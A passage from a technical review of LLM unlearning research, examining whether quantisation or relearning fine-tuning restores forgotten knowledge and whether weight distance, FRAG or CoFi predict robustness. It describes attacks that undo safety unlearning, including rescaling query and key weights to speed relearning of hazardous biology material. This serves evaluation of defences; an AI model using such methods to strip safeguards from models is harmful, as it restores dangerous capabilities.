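Whether an update survives rounding depends on how far each weight moves relative to the rounding step, not on the total distance. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, NPO typically changed each weight of Llama-3.2-1B by about 0.00003. If a billion weights each moved by that amount, the L2 distance would be 0.95. With a 4-bit step of 0.01, only about 0.3 per cent of them would cross a rounding boundary, assuming that the weights are spread evenly between boundaries. An update that moved 9,000 weights by 0.01 each would have the same L2 distance, but all its changes would survive rounding.

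The dense update has another odd property. About 3 million weights do cross a boundary, and each of them jumps by a full step:

| Difference between original and unlearned model | Before rounding | After rounding to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights that differ | 100% | 0.3% |
| L1 norm | 30,000 | about 30,000 |
| L2 norm | 0.95 | about 17 |

Rounding therefore makes 99.7 per cent of the weights identical but moves the two models further apart in L2 distance. It concentrates the update on a small and fairly arbitrary set of weights without reducing the total change. So the match that Zhang and colleagues correctly report doesn't fully explain why the models behave alike.

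The rounding error may be the missing part. With a step of 0.01, the error is typically about 0.003 per weight, roughly a hundred times the change made by unlearning. In a model with a billion weights, rounding alone moves the model a distance of about 90. A rounded unlearned model can therefore be very far from the original and still behave like it.

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on this error. They argue that unlearning succeeds only in a narrow region of weight space, so a modest disturbance in many directions is enough to push the model out of it. They approximate the effect of rounding on the unlearning loss as

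$$\mathcal{L}(W_Q) \approx \mathcal{L}(W) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the rounding error, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of curvatures at the unlearned weights $W$. If the slope or the curvature is large, a small error can undo the forgetting. As evidence, they plot the losses around one model unlearned on the news articles. The forget loss changes much more sharply than the retain loss along two random directions.

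Their remedy simulates rounding in the most sensitive parts of the network during unlearning, and updates only the layers that matter most for the forget set. With gradient ascent and retain training, it lowered the score for knowledge of the forgotten news after 4-bit rounding from 50.1 to 28.3, but the score on retained news also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8. The two explanations are compatible, and adding random noise the size of the rounding error to an unlearned model would help to distinguish them. If the noise restored the forgotten text as much as rounding does, fragility would be the better explanation.

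### Later tests of 4-bit rounding

The large recoveries of 2024 have not appeared in every later test. Abitante and colleagues ran the same four combinations of methods on both MUSE datasets, with their own settings for how strongly to protect utility. They measured recitation and factual knowledge of the forgotten material at full precision and at 4 bits, which gives 16 comparisons. At 4 bits, only one score rose, by one point, while two stayed at zero and 13 fell, much as the original model's scores did.

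Part of the reason is that some of these models had forgotten very little, so rounding had little to restore. Gradient ascent with retain training, for example, still scored 52.2 for reciting the news articles, compared with 56.9 for the original model. But the same method reduced recitation of the novels from 99.7 to zero, and the score stayed at zero after rounding, whereas the equivalent score in Zhang and colleagues' test rose to 17.9. Recovery by rounding evidently depends on how someone applies an unlearning method, not only on which method they use.

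Abitante and colleagues nevertheless present their results as support for the small-change explanation. They recommend low-rank adapters (LoRA) because these tolerate learning rates high enough to push weights across rounding boundaries. The adapters often helped. On the novels, after 4-bit rounding, NPO with retain training had a utility score of 58.1 with LoRA and 50.2 without it. This is mainly evidence that LoRA protects utility, because even the models trained without it recovered almost none of the unlearned material.

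Two other methods were also fairly robust to rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP at either 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding reduced utility somewhat. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the unlearned model's score for reciting the news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and its score for knowledge of them from 19.4 to 28.8. Both scores remained below those of a retrained model after the same rounding (20.1 and 35.4). On the novels, neither score rose.

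### Why rounding restored nothing in image classifiers

Siddiqui and colleagues also rounded the weights of their image classifiers to fewer and fewer bits. Accuracy on the forgotten images stayed where unlearning had left it until precision approached 8 bits, when the classifiers stopped working. Accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes then jumped to 100 per cent in most cases, but only because the broken classifiers labelled every image "airplane".

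The researchers suggest that language models behave differently because they have far more weights, on the order of 100 billion, so unlearning changes each one very little. The MUSE models had only about 7 billion, but the point about small changes may still be right. Siddiqui and colleagues' chart of distances has marks at 10 and 100. In a network with 11 million weights, a distance of 10 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.003 per weight, a hundred times NPO's typical change to Llama-3.2-1B. Changes of that size are much more likely to survive rounding.

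The contrast with language models is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues' language models recovered at 4 bits but hardly at all at 8 bits. The image classifiers had already collapsed by about 8 bits, so their results don't show how coarser rounding would affect a classifier that still worked.

The classifiers do show that unlearning can survive rounding and still not resist relearning, because a weight change can be too large for rounding to erase but easy to reverse with further training. Models unlearned with SCRUB and circuit breakers kept their low accuracy on the forgotten images when the researchers rounded the weights, but fine-tuning on the retain set almost completely reversed the unlearning.

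## Language-model tests of distance against other predictors

Siddiqui and colleagues found that distance predicted resistance to relearning in small image classifiers. Chen and colleagues tested this in language models and compared distance with their own score, which depends on which weights moved. They conclude that their score predicts recovery far better. Their results show that distance is a poor predictor, but the evidence for their score is weaker than it first appears.

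### The models and attacks

Most tests used Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, which were trained on all of TOFU's invented authors and then made to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. The researchers tried four dense methods (gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU) and two kinds of pruning. Selective Pruning, an earlier method, removes whole neurons that respond more to forget data than to retain data. Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which the researchers designed, sets individual weights to zero.

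They attacked each unlearned model by fine-tuning it on retain data, forget data or both for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001. Recovery is the rise in extraction strength, which measures how easily a model can complete the forgotten answers. They also ran a smaller set of tests on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr and attacking only with retain data.

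### How FRAG is calculated

The new score is the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, or FRAG. It is high if an update changed weights that matter for the forget data and left alone those that matter for the retain data. Such an update should last because, as explained earlier, training can't restore a weight if the attacker's data never activates its input. In symbols, if output $y_i$ is the sum of each input $x_j$ times its weight $W_{ij}$, the slope of the loss $\ell$ with respect to one weight is

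$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y_i}\,x_j$$

This is zero whenever $x_j$ is zero.

To calculate FRAG, the researchers run the original model on 128 short samples of forget data and 128 of retain data. They record the average activity of each input on the two sets, $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$, and give every weight two importance values:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

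A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. If a weight is 0.02 and its input has an activity of 3 on forget data and 1 on retain data, its forget importance is 0.06 and its retain importance is about 0.007.

If $D$ is the list of squared weight changes, then

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional, and close to 0 when the large values in one line up with small values in the other. Doubling an update doubles its distance but leaves its FRAG score unchanged. The scores below are FRAG multiplied by 100, as in the paper.

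The gradient argument is weaker against an attacker with forget data, and it may also be weak against one with only retain data. Few inputs are completely inactive on retain data, and the attacks used AdamW, which moves a weight by roughly the learning rate even if its gradient is small. A weakly active input may therefore offer little protection.

### Rank correlations with recovery

The researchers compared the two predictors using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. A good predictor of robustness should correlate strongly and negatively with recovery, because models that score high on it should recover little.

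They left out gradient ascent, which had often ruined the model, and used the attack with both kinds of data. That gave 30 models, covering five methods, three forget-set sizes and two Llama sizes. FRP chooses weights by the same importance values that FRAG uses, so it is almost bound to score well. They therefore repeated the calculation on the 24 models made without FRP.

| Models | Distance, with FRP | Distance, without FRP | FRAG, with FRP | FRAG, without FRP |
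|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| Llama, 3 billion | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

Distance predicts robustness poorly in these tests. Its correlation almost disappears without FRP, and on the larger model it changes sign, to +0.13. That value comes from only 12 models and is indistinguishable from zero, so it doesn't show that moving further makes a model easier to attack.

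The reported FRAG correlations don't match the paper's own data. The distances, FRAG scores and recovery values it lists for individual models reproduce the distance correlations, but they give FRAG correlations of about −0.60 with FRP included and −0.30 without it. Rounding has left several dense models with identical FRAG scores, but this can't explain the discrepancy. On the smaller Llama, no way of breaking the ties gives a correlation stronger than about −0.70, whereas the paper reports −0.92.

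Simply labelling each of the 30 models "pruned" or "trained" predicts recovery just as well as the published scores do. The label's correlation with recovery is about −0.64, or −0.44 without FRP. FRAG may carry more information than this label, as the reported correlations imply, but the published scores don't show it.

### Two clusters of distances

These are the averages for the 1-billion-weight Llama over the three sizes of forget set, again with the attack that used both kinds of data:

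| Method | Distance | FRAG | Extraction strength before attack | Rise after attack | Utility before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.318 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.205 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.637 | 0.561 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.315 | 0.199 |
| FRP | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.384 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.113 | 0.486 |

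The dense methods all moved the model a distance of about 1, and the pruning methods about 100. The pruned models recovered less, as their greater distance would predict, but distance did not predict recovery within either group. NPO and RMU moved the model almost equally far, but the RMU models recovered three times as much. Selective Pruning moved the model further than FRP did, but its models recovered more than twice as much.

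Among the dense models, greater distance tends to go with more recovery, not less. Excluding gradient ascent, the correlation is +0.25 for the nine dense models with 1 billion weights and +0.52 for the nine with 3 billion. These samples are small, but a positive correlation is plausible because a larger forgetting task moves the weights further and also leaves more for an attack to restore. When GradDiff had to forget 10 per cent of the authors instead of 1 per cent, distance rose from 0.31 to 0.77 and recovery from 0.170 to 0.430.

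FRAG doesn't rank the dense methods correctly either. It puts the four in the table in exactly the reverse order, scoring RMU highest and NPO lowest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates dense from selective updates much better than it ranks dense ones. This is a serious limitation because most unlearning methods are dense, and a developer can already see whether a model has been pruned.

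### A large distance with nothing to recover

The random-noise control on the Qwen model shows that distance alone can be misleading. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 moved the model a distance of 404, close to FRP's 443. But the model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, so it had forgotten almost nothing. After the attack it scored 53.5 per cent.

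A low recovery figure is evidence of robustness only if the model had forgotten something before the attack. The noisy model had not, so the attack had nothing to restore. Judged only by its distance, or only by its change during the attack, it would seem as robust as the FRP model, whose accuracy went from 42.9 to 41.7 per cent.

Noise also shows why FRAG subtracts the retain term. Random changes affect all weights alike, so they overlap substantially with both the forget and retain importance values. The noisy model's cosine with forget importance was about 0.38, higher than FRP's 0.22. Subtracting the retain cosine reduces the noisy model's FRAG score to 0.39, compared with 9.20 for FRP. The noisy model still scores higher than RMU (0.19), even though RMU removed some knowledge, lowering accuracy to 47.9 per cent before the attack brought it back to 55.2.

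One result from the same tests favours distance as a predictor. GradDiff moved the Qwen model a distance of 507, further than either pruning method, and reduced its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 24.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. The attack raised this to only 27.5 per cent. FRAG gave the GradDiff model 0.004, the lowest score of any Qwen model. Chen and colleagues excluded the model as degenerate, but that is hard to justify if the FRP model stays in. The GradDiff model scored 72.6 per cent on the general-knowledge exam MMLU before the attack and 69.3 after it, compared with 66.8 and 70.7 for the FRP model. GradDiff's distance also shows that dense updates don't always stay within a distance of about 1.

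### How utility and settings change the comparison

Utility matters as much as initial forgetting when judging unlearning. Using gradient ascent to make the smaller Llama forget 10 per cent of the authors reduced extraction strength to 0.033, but it also reduced utility to zero. Training on forget and retain data then raised extraction strength to 0.486 and utility to 0.601, about the level of a model retrained without those authors. The initial forgetting had come from general damage to the model, and repairing that damage brought the answers back.

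The settings used for unlearning can also matter more than the choice of method. In the researchers' main tests, the NPO model made to forget 10 per cent of the authors had a utility of 0.402, and its extraction strength rose by 0.300 under attack. Their study of attack settings, described earlier, used a different NPO model with a utility of 0.568. Under the same attack, its extraction strength rose by only 0.052, slightly less than the 0.058 for FRP, which had a utility of 0.405. FRP still ended with the lower extraction strength (0.120 against 0.137) because it had forgotten more before the attack.

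FRP kept this lead under every attack in the study that recovered a meaningful amount from any model, but its protection weakens with more training. After ten epochs, FRP's extraction strength was 0.752, not far below NPO's 0.820.

### Different recovery at the same distance

The clearest evidence against distance comes from comparing the two pruning methods. The researchers varied how many weights each one removed from the smaller Llama until the distances nearly matched:

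| Method and share of MLP weights pruned | Distance | Extraction strength before attack | Rise after attack | Utility before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Pruning, 2.5% | 86.3 | 0.274 | 0.173 | 0.539 |
| FRP, 1.5% | 89.1 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.483 |
| Selective Pruning, 5% | 120.1 | 0.131 | 0.144 | 0.499 |
| FRP, 4% | 122.8 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.366 |

At about the same distance, the models pruned by Selective Pruning recovered two to three times as much as the FRP models. They also kept more utility, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive. FRP at 1.5 per cent and Selective Pruning at 5 per cent had similar utility, which makes comparing them fairer. There, FRP moved the model three quarters as far, left less knowledge to extract, and allowed about half as much recovery. This is good evidence that it matters which weights a method changes.

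RMU models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP models at similar levels of utility. This is a rather easy test for FRP, since RMU was the easiest dense method to reverse. A comparison with the better NPO model would have been more informative.

When FRP is the only method, greater distance does go with less recovery. As the share of pruned weights rose from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the distance grew from 61 to 178, and the rise in extraction strength after an attack with retain data alone fell from 0.055 to 0.026. But utility also fell, from 0.544 to 0.143, so the most heavily pruned model may recover less only because it is less capable.

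Both kinds of pruning may resist attack better than dense methods because they make larger changes to individual weights. The weights that FRP set to zero had a typical size of about 0.023. At the batch size of 32 that the researchers give for their shortest attack, an epoch on all 4,000 TOFU questions takes 125 steps, which can move a weight by only about 0.00125 at this learning rate. The attack therefore can't restore the pruned weights, whatever data it uses, but it can reverse a typical dense change of 0.00003 in a few steps. This explanation doesn't require the weights to be specific to the forget data. It can't explain the gap between FRP and Selective Pruning, so the placement of the changes probably matters too.

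### Other versions of the test

FRAG's success depends on which measure of importance it uses. On the 15 models with 1 billion weights, Chen and colleagues replaced the activity-based measure with four others. Two of them, based on curvature and on average gradients, gave correlations of −0.79 and −0.84. But Fisher information, the squared gradient, gave +0.57, the wrong sign. The activity-based measure may well be the best choice, but the researchers need to confirm that on models outside this comparison.

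They also measured the barrier on the straight line between the original and unlearned models, as Siddiqui and colleagues had done for classifiers. None of the 42 models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or FRP had a barrier, although these models differed greatly in how much they recovered. Only Selective Pruning produced barriers. In these tests, linear mode connectivity was an even less useful predictor than distance.

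All 30 models in the main comparison belong to one family, and the researchers used a single random seed. Three versions of NPO on the same Llama model are not independent evidence, so the sample is effectively smaller than 30. On a third benchmark, MUSE's news articles, FRP and Selective Pruning showed nearly equal rises of 0.067 and 0.072.

### Changes in sensitivity

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* proposes a different measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi. It records how sensitive the loss on a particular set of texts is to each weight, by averaging the squared gradient over those texts. If $\hat F(\theta)$ is the resulting list for the original model and $\hat F(\theta')$ the list for the unlearned one, the shift is

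$$\Delta\text{CoFi} = \frac{\|\hat F(\theta) - \hat F(\theta')\|}{\|\hat F(\theta)\|} \times 100\%$$

This compares the models' sensitivities, not their weights, so a short move into a very different region can produce a large shift.

The relearning attack mentioned earlier trained each of eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on 50 forget documents. The CoFi shift on forget data had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with recovery ($p = 0.03$), so models whose sensitivity had changed more tended to recover more. The correlation would be negative if a large internal change were a sign of durable removal.

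Initial forgetting probably explains most of this correlation. In the five models that had forgotten something and still worked, the attack restored almost everything, so each recovered about as much as it had lost. Their accuracy on the biology questions ranged from 27 to 64 per cent before the attack and was 69 or 70 per cent after it, the same as the original model's. The version unlearned with DPO had the largest shift of the five, at 7.6 per cent, but recovered the least because it had forgotten the least. Three other versions had barely changed, so they had nothing to recover, which raises the correlation.

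The remaining three models had collapsed, which the researchers detect from a large CoFi shift on ordinary Wikipedia text (11 to 15 per cent in these models). They regained almost nothing, but on Zephyr a gradient ascent model also classed as collapsed regained 16.5 points, so collapse doesn't always prevent recovery.

CoFi is also a slow way to avoid running an attack. A full TRIAGE evaluation takes two to three hours for a model of up to 8 billion weights. The attack takes only about 63 steps, and the unlearning runs, most of which had 500 steps, finished in 10 to 15 minutes.

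### Dominant and minor components

The measures so far use weights or gradients. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget data and used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest.

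Suppose $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activity in the original model, after unlearning and after an attack, and $v_k$ is the direction of component $k$. The share of the change that the attack reverses is

$$\frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

A value of 1 means that the change from unlearning is completely reversed, and 0 means that it remains. The researchers found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and that attacks often reverse more than 90 per cent of those changes. Attacks reversed less of the change to minor components.

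Their explanation is that the dominant directions are common to many examples, so almost any related training data pushes on them. In a simplified model of training, they derive that after $T$ steps an attack has reversed about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

of the change along component $k$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of activity along it and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1, twenty steps reverse 86 per cent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, they reverse 2 per cent. The derivation assumes that the model responds linearly to weight changes, and that the attacker's data has the same dominant directions as the forget data.

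If this is right, an unlearning method should concentrate on the minor components. The researchers' method, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the average activity and the leading components before calculating the unlearning loss. To check that it matters which directions they remove, they also tried removing the same number of middle-ranking or random ones. The attack trained on 80 per cent of the forget questions. The table gives accuracy on the other 20 per cent, which shared as little information as possible with the questions used in the attack:

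| Directions removed | Cybersecurity, before attack | After | Biology, before attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Middle-ranking | 19.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| Random | 19.9% | 37.6% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

Removing the dominant directions gave the best result on both subjects. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the rise in accuracy, which on cybersecurity was 5.7 points with the dominant directions removed and more than 17 with the others. This comparison overstates the benefit, because guessing gives 25 per cent on these questions. A model that scores 20 is avoiding the right answers, and can rise to 25 without regaining any knowledge. The scores after the attack differ by 5 or 6 points on cybersecurity and about 3 on biology.

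All three versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates, and CIR accounted for more of the drop in accuracy than Minor Component Unlearning did. With the underlying method alone, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was 55.8 per cent. Adding CIR reduced it to 37.2 per cent, and then adding Minor Component Unlearning reduced it to 31.6 per cent. Adding Minor Component Unlearning to RMU without CIR made almost no difference (54.6 against 53.9 per cent).

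This account gives a reason why distance can fail, since two updates of the same length can change the model's activity in very different directions. Some experiments support it as an explanation of why unlearning is fragile, but Xiao and colleagues don't compare their measure with distance or test whether it predicts which of several unlearning methods will last.

### The wording of the relearning data

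Recovery also depends on the data the attacker uses, which no comparison of the original and unlearned weights can capture. The same unlearned model, at the same distance from the original, may recover a great deal from one dataset and nothing from another.

Yoon and colleagues attribute much of this variation to wording. They measured the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

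$$1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

In the TOFU test mentioned earlier, questions about other authors restored the forgotten authors' names after 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent. These questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions. Questions about the forgotten authors themselves had a similarity of 0.23 and restored none of the names.

The researchers trace this to the stock phrases that TOFU's answers repeat, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning suppressed these phrases more than the names that follow them. Training on the same format restores the phrases, and the names return with them. The training gradients fit this explanation. On the unlearned model, questions with the same format pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as the forgotten questions, while questions about the same authors pushed them in a much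 less similar direction.

The remedy was to have GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions before unlearning, which reduced the similarity from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased questions, the similarly worded attack no longer recovered any names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget and kept more of its other knowledge. Its answers on the retain set scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 for ordinary unlearning.

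The evidence that similar wording drives recovery is strong for TOFU, whose questions are unusually repetitive, but weaker elsewhere. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored trivia about as well as text about Harry Potter did. The filler's similarity to the target questions was 0.182 and the Harry Potter text's was 0.189, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the nearly equal recovery to these nearly equal scores. But if meaningless filler scores 0.18, any unrelated text would probably score about the same. In that case, similar wording can't be what restored the trivia, and almost any further training may have been enough.

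## Mathematical limits: equal functions at different distances

In the language-model tests, models at the same distance from the original recovered by very different amounts. Conversely, it can be shown without experiment that two models can give the same output for every input and still be almost any distance apart, because many settings of the weights produce the same function. Changing from one such setting to another is called a reparameterisation.

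### Rescaling queries and keys

Attention provides a simple example. At each word position, an attention head multiplies the incoming activity $x$ by one matrix, $W_Q$, to get a query, and by another, $W_K$, to get a key. How much position $i$ draws on position $j$ depends on the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. Multiplying all the query weights by a number $a$ and dividing all the key weights by $a$ leaves this product unchanged:

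$$(aW_Q x_i)\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{a}W_K x_j\right) = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

Everything the model computes from these products also stays the same. But the query weights have changed by $(a-1)W_Q$ and the key weights by $(\tfrac{1}{a}-1)W_K$, so the distance is

$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{(a-1)^2\|W_Q\|_F^2 + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{a}\right)^2\|W_K\|_F^2}$$

If $a = 8$ and both matrices have a norm of 10, the distance is $\sqrt{70^2 + 8.75^2}$, or about 70.5. With $a = 12$ it is about 110, close to how far Llama-3.2-1B moved when Chen and colleagues pruned 3 per cent of its MLP weights. Only the range of the number format limits how large $a$ can be.

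Rescaling the original model in this way produces a model that is 70.5 away from it but keeps all its capabilities. A developer could also make a poorly unlearned model meet any distance threshold with a single pass over its weights, without data or training.

Linear mode connectivity has the same weakness. Halfway along the straight line between the two versions, the query weights are 4.5 times their original size and the key weights 0.5625 times. Their products are therefore about 2.5 times too large, which could create a barrier between two models that behave identically.

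### Reordering hidden units

The hidden units of an MLP can also swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the output, because the layer's output is a sum over units. Suppose a network has one input, one output and two hidden units. The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has 5 and −2. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (1, 5, 3, −2) to (5, 1, −2, 3), a distance of $\sqrt{82}$, or about 9.1.

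The units in a layer with $n$ hidden units can be ordered in $n!$ ways. Shuffling the units of a large layer typically moves its weights by about $\sqrt{2}$ times their norm, if the weights of different units are unrelated. Shuffling leaves the norm unchanged, so it can never move the weights by more than twice their norm, but rescaling can move them arbitrarily far.

### How far this undermines published distances

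Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made an earlier version of this argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. Some researchers believed that a network performs better on new data if training ends in a flat region, where small weight changes hardly affect the loss. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. In these networks, multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged. Dinh and colleagues showed that this rescaling can make the region around a solution arbitrarily sharp by common measures, so those measures can't by themselves explain good performance.

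The argument proves that distance can mislead, but it doesn't show that most published distances do. Ordinary fine-tuning tends not to rescale queries against keys. The loss doesn't change along the rescaling direction, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and a small step of plain gradient descent causes almost no rescaling. Adam-family optimisers and weight decay can cause some drift, but models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are unlikely to differ mainly by a rescaling. The counterexample matters most when someone has a reason to manipulate the weights or wants to use distance as a guarantee.

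### How rescaling changes the speed of learning

A reparameterisation leaves the outputs unchanged but can affect how quickly the model learns. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show why for plain gradient descent. Suppose a reparameterisation multiplies the vector of weights $\theta$ by an invertible matrix $A$, and the loss satisfies $\mathcal{L}(A\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for all weights. Differentiating both sides gives the gradient at the new weights:

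$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(A\theta) = A^{-\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Gradient descent subtracts $h$ times this gradient from $A\theta$. Multiplying the result by $A^{-1}$ expresses the step in terms of the old weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - h\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Without the reparameterisation, the step would be $h\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$. The extra matrix, called a preconditioner, speeds up learning in some directions and slows it in others. In the attention example, it divides the effective learning rate of the query weights by $a^2$ and multiplies that of the key weights by $a^2$, so $a = 8$ changes each rate by a factor of 64. If the two matrices have equal norms, $a = 1/8$ gives the same distance but the opposite effect on learning.

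Rosati, Carbo and colleagues demonstrated a related effect with a small news classifier that passed a frozen language model's features through a fixed matrix and then a trainable one. The trainable matrix started at zero, so shrinking the fixed matrix could not affect the starting outputs. At full size, the classifier typically reached 70 per cent accuracy after one update. With the fixed matrix at 5 per cent of its size, it took 51 updates, and at 1 per cent it did not reach that accuracy within 500. These reductions move the fixed matrix by 95 and 99 per cent of its norm, so almost equal distances had very different effects on learning. Raising the learning rate by the right amount cancels the slowdown exactly.

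Another of their tests contradicts the distance hypothesis more directly. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news stories into four topics, then made it unlearn two of them. The unlearned model took 280 updates to recover, but only 25 after rescaling with $a = 32$, with the same training batches and choice of learning rates. The rescaling moved each query matrix by 31 times its norm, so the version that recovered faster was almost certainly much further from the original. This comparison used a single random seed, but a more than tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

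### A model trained on filtered data

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues then tested two language models with 6.9 billion weights from *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues' study of pretraining data. One was trained on unfiltered text and the other on text with dangerous biology material removed. Filtering should remove knowledge especially thoroughly, since the model is never trained on the excluded documents.

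The attack fine-tuned each model on most of WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates and tested it on 100 others. The researchers also rescaled the queries and keys of the filtered model to make it learn faster, and those of the unfiltered model to make it learn more slowly. The accuracies below are averages over three seeds:

| Model | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
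|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed by rescaling | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up by rescaling | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance. Slowing the unfiltered model reversed the order, making the model trained on the dangerous material look at least as resistant as the filtered one.

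Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's reported resistance is an artefact of how its weights are represented, and that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once this is taken into account. Elsewhere in the paper they limit the conclusion to these runs and this number of updates, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

The held-out questions are the better test of knowledge, because a model can memorise the answers to the training questions. On the held-out questions, rescaling narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 questions and three seeds, the remaining gap could be real or due to chance.

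A more serious gap in the evidence is that the researchers never tried to speed up the unfiltered model. If an attacker can choose the scaling, a fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model. Rescaling might have made the unfiltered model faster too and restored its lead. The researchers also used only plain gradient descent at one learning rate, and the preconditioning result does not apply unchanged to the Adam-family optimisers that most relearning attacks use.

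The slowed unfiltered model is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the missing comparison. Its outputs were unchanged and it had trained on everything the filter would have removed, yet it learned slowly. Slow recovery under one attack therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the underlying knowledge.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues had earlier found that the filtered model's resistance was sensitive to attack settings. The model did not reach 60 per cent on the biology questions within 510 steps at one learning rate, but reached it in about 126 steps at three times that rate. That was still about twice as many steps as the most resistant unlearned version of Llama took at the same rate. The comparison is between different base models, so it can't show how much of the delay came from filtering.

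### Why distance can't guarantee a recovery time

Suppose a developer claims that a model at distance $r$ from the original needs at least $B(r)$ updates to recover, and that $B$ rises without limit as $r$ grows. An attacker who holds the weights can rescale them before training. Let $T$ be the number of updates needed from the scaling that requires the fewest. $T$ is the same for every rescaled version of the model, because the attacker can turn any of them into any other. But their distances from the original have no upper limit, so $B(r)$ exceeds $T$ for some version, and the claim is false.

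Replacing distance with a quantity that rescaling doesn't affect avoids this contradiction but still leaves a limit. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues point out that such a quantity gives the same guarantee $B$ for every version. If $\tau(a)$ is the number of updates the attack needs after rescaling by $a$, then

$$B \le \min_a \tau(a)$$

For the unlearned BERT-Tiny model, no such guarantee could therefore exceed 25 updates, even though the released version took 280. The limit does not matter if every version is slow, but if only the released version is slow, an attacker can remove that protection in one pass over the weights.

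This reasoning applies to someone who can edit the weights directly. A customer who can only submit data to a commercial fine-tuning service can't rescale the model first, so a slow scaling could still hinder an attack made through the service.

### Slowing training on purpose

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues designed a defence, SpecDef, that slows training by reparameterising the model. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large factor, then inserts extra layers that cancel the change. The outputs stay almost the same, but the loss becomes so sharply curved that an ordinary training step breaks the model. Parameter distance between the original and modified models is undefined because they have different numbers of weights.

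SpecDef with a factor of 10,000 stopped every relearning attack on an unlearned Llama model at all five learning rates tested. The attacks broke the model within about 13 steps on average. The researchers count this as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model. In a separate check, the defence changed general benchmark scores by no more than about one point.

The researchers also applied SpecDef to a Llama model that had not undergone unlearning. Training broke this model almost as quickly, after 10 to 16 steps on average. They take this as further evidence that a model's initial distance from the harmful objective has little effect on SpecDef's resistance.

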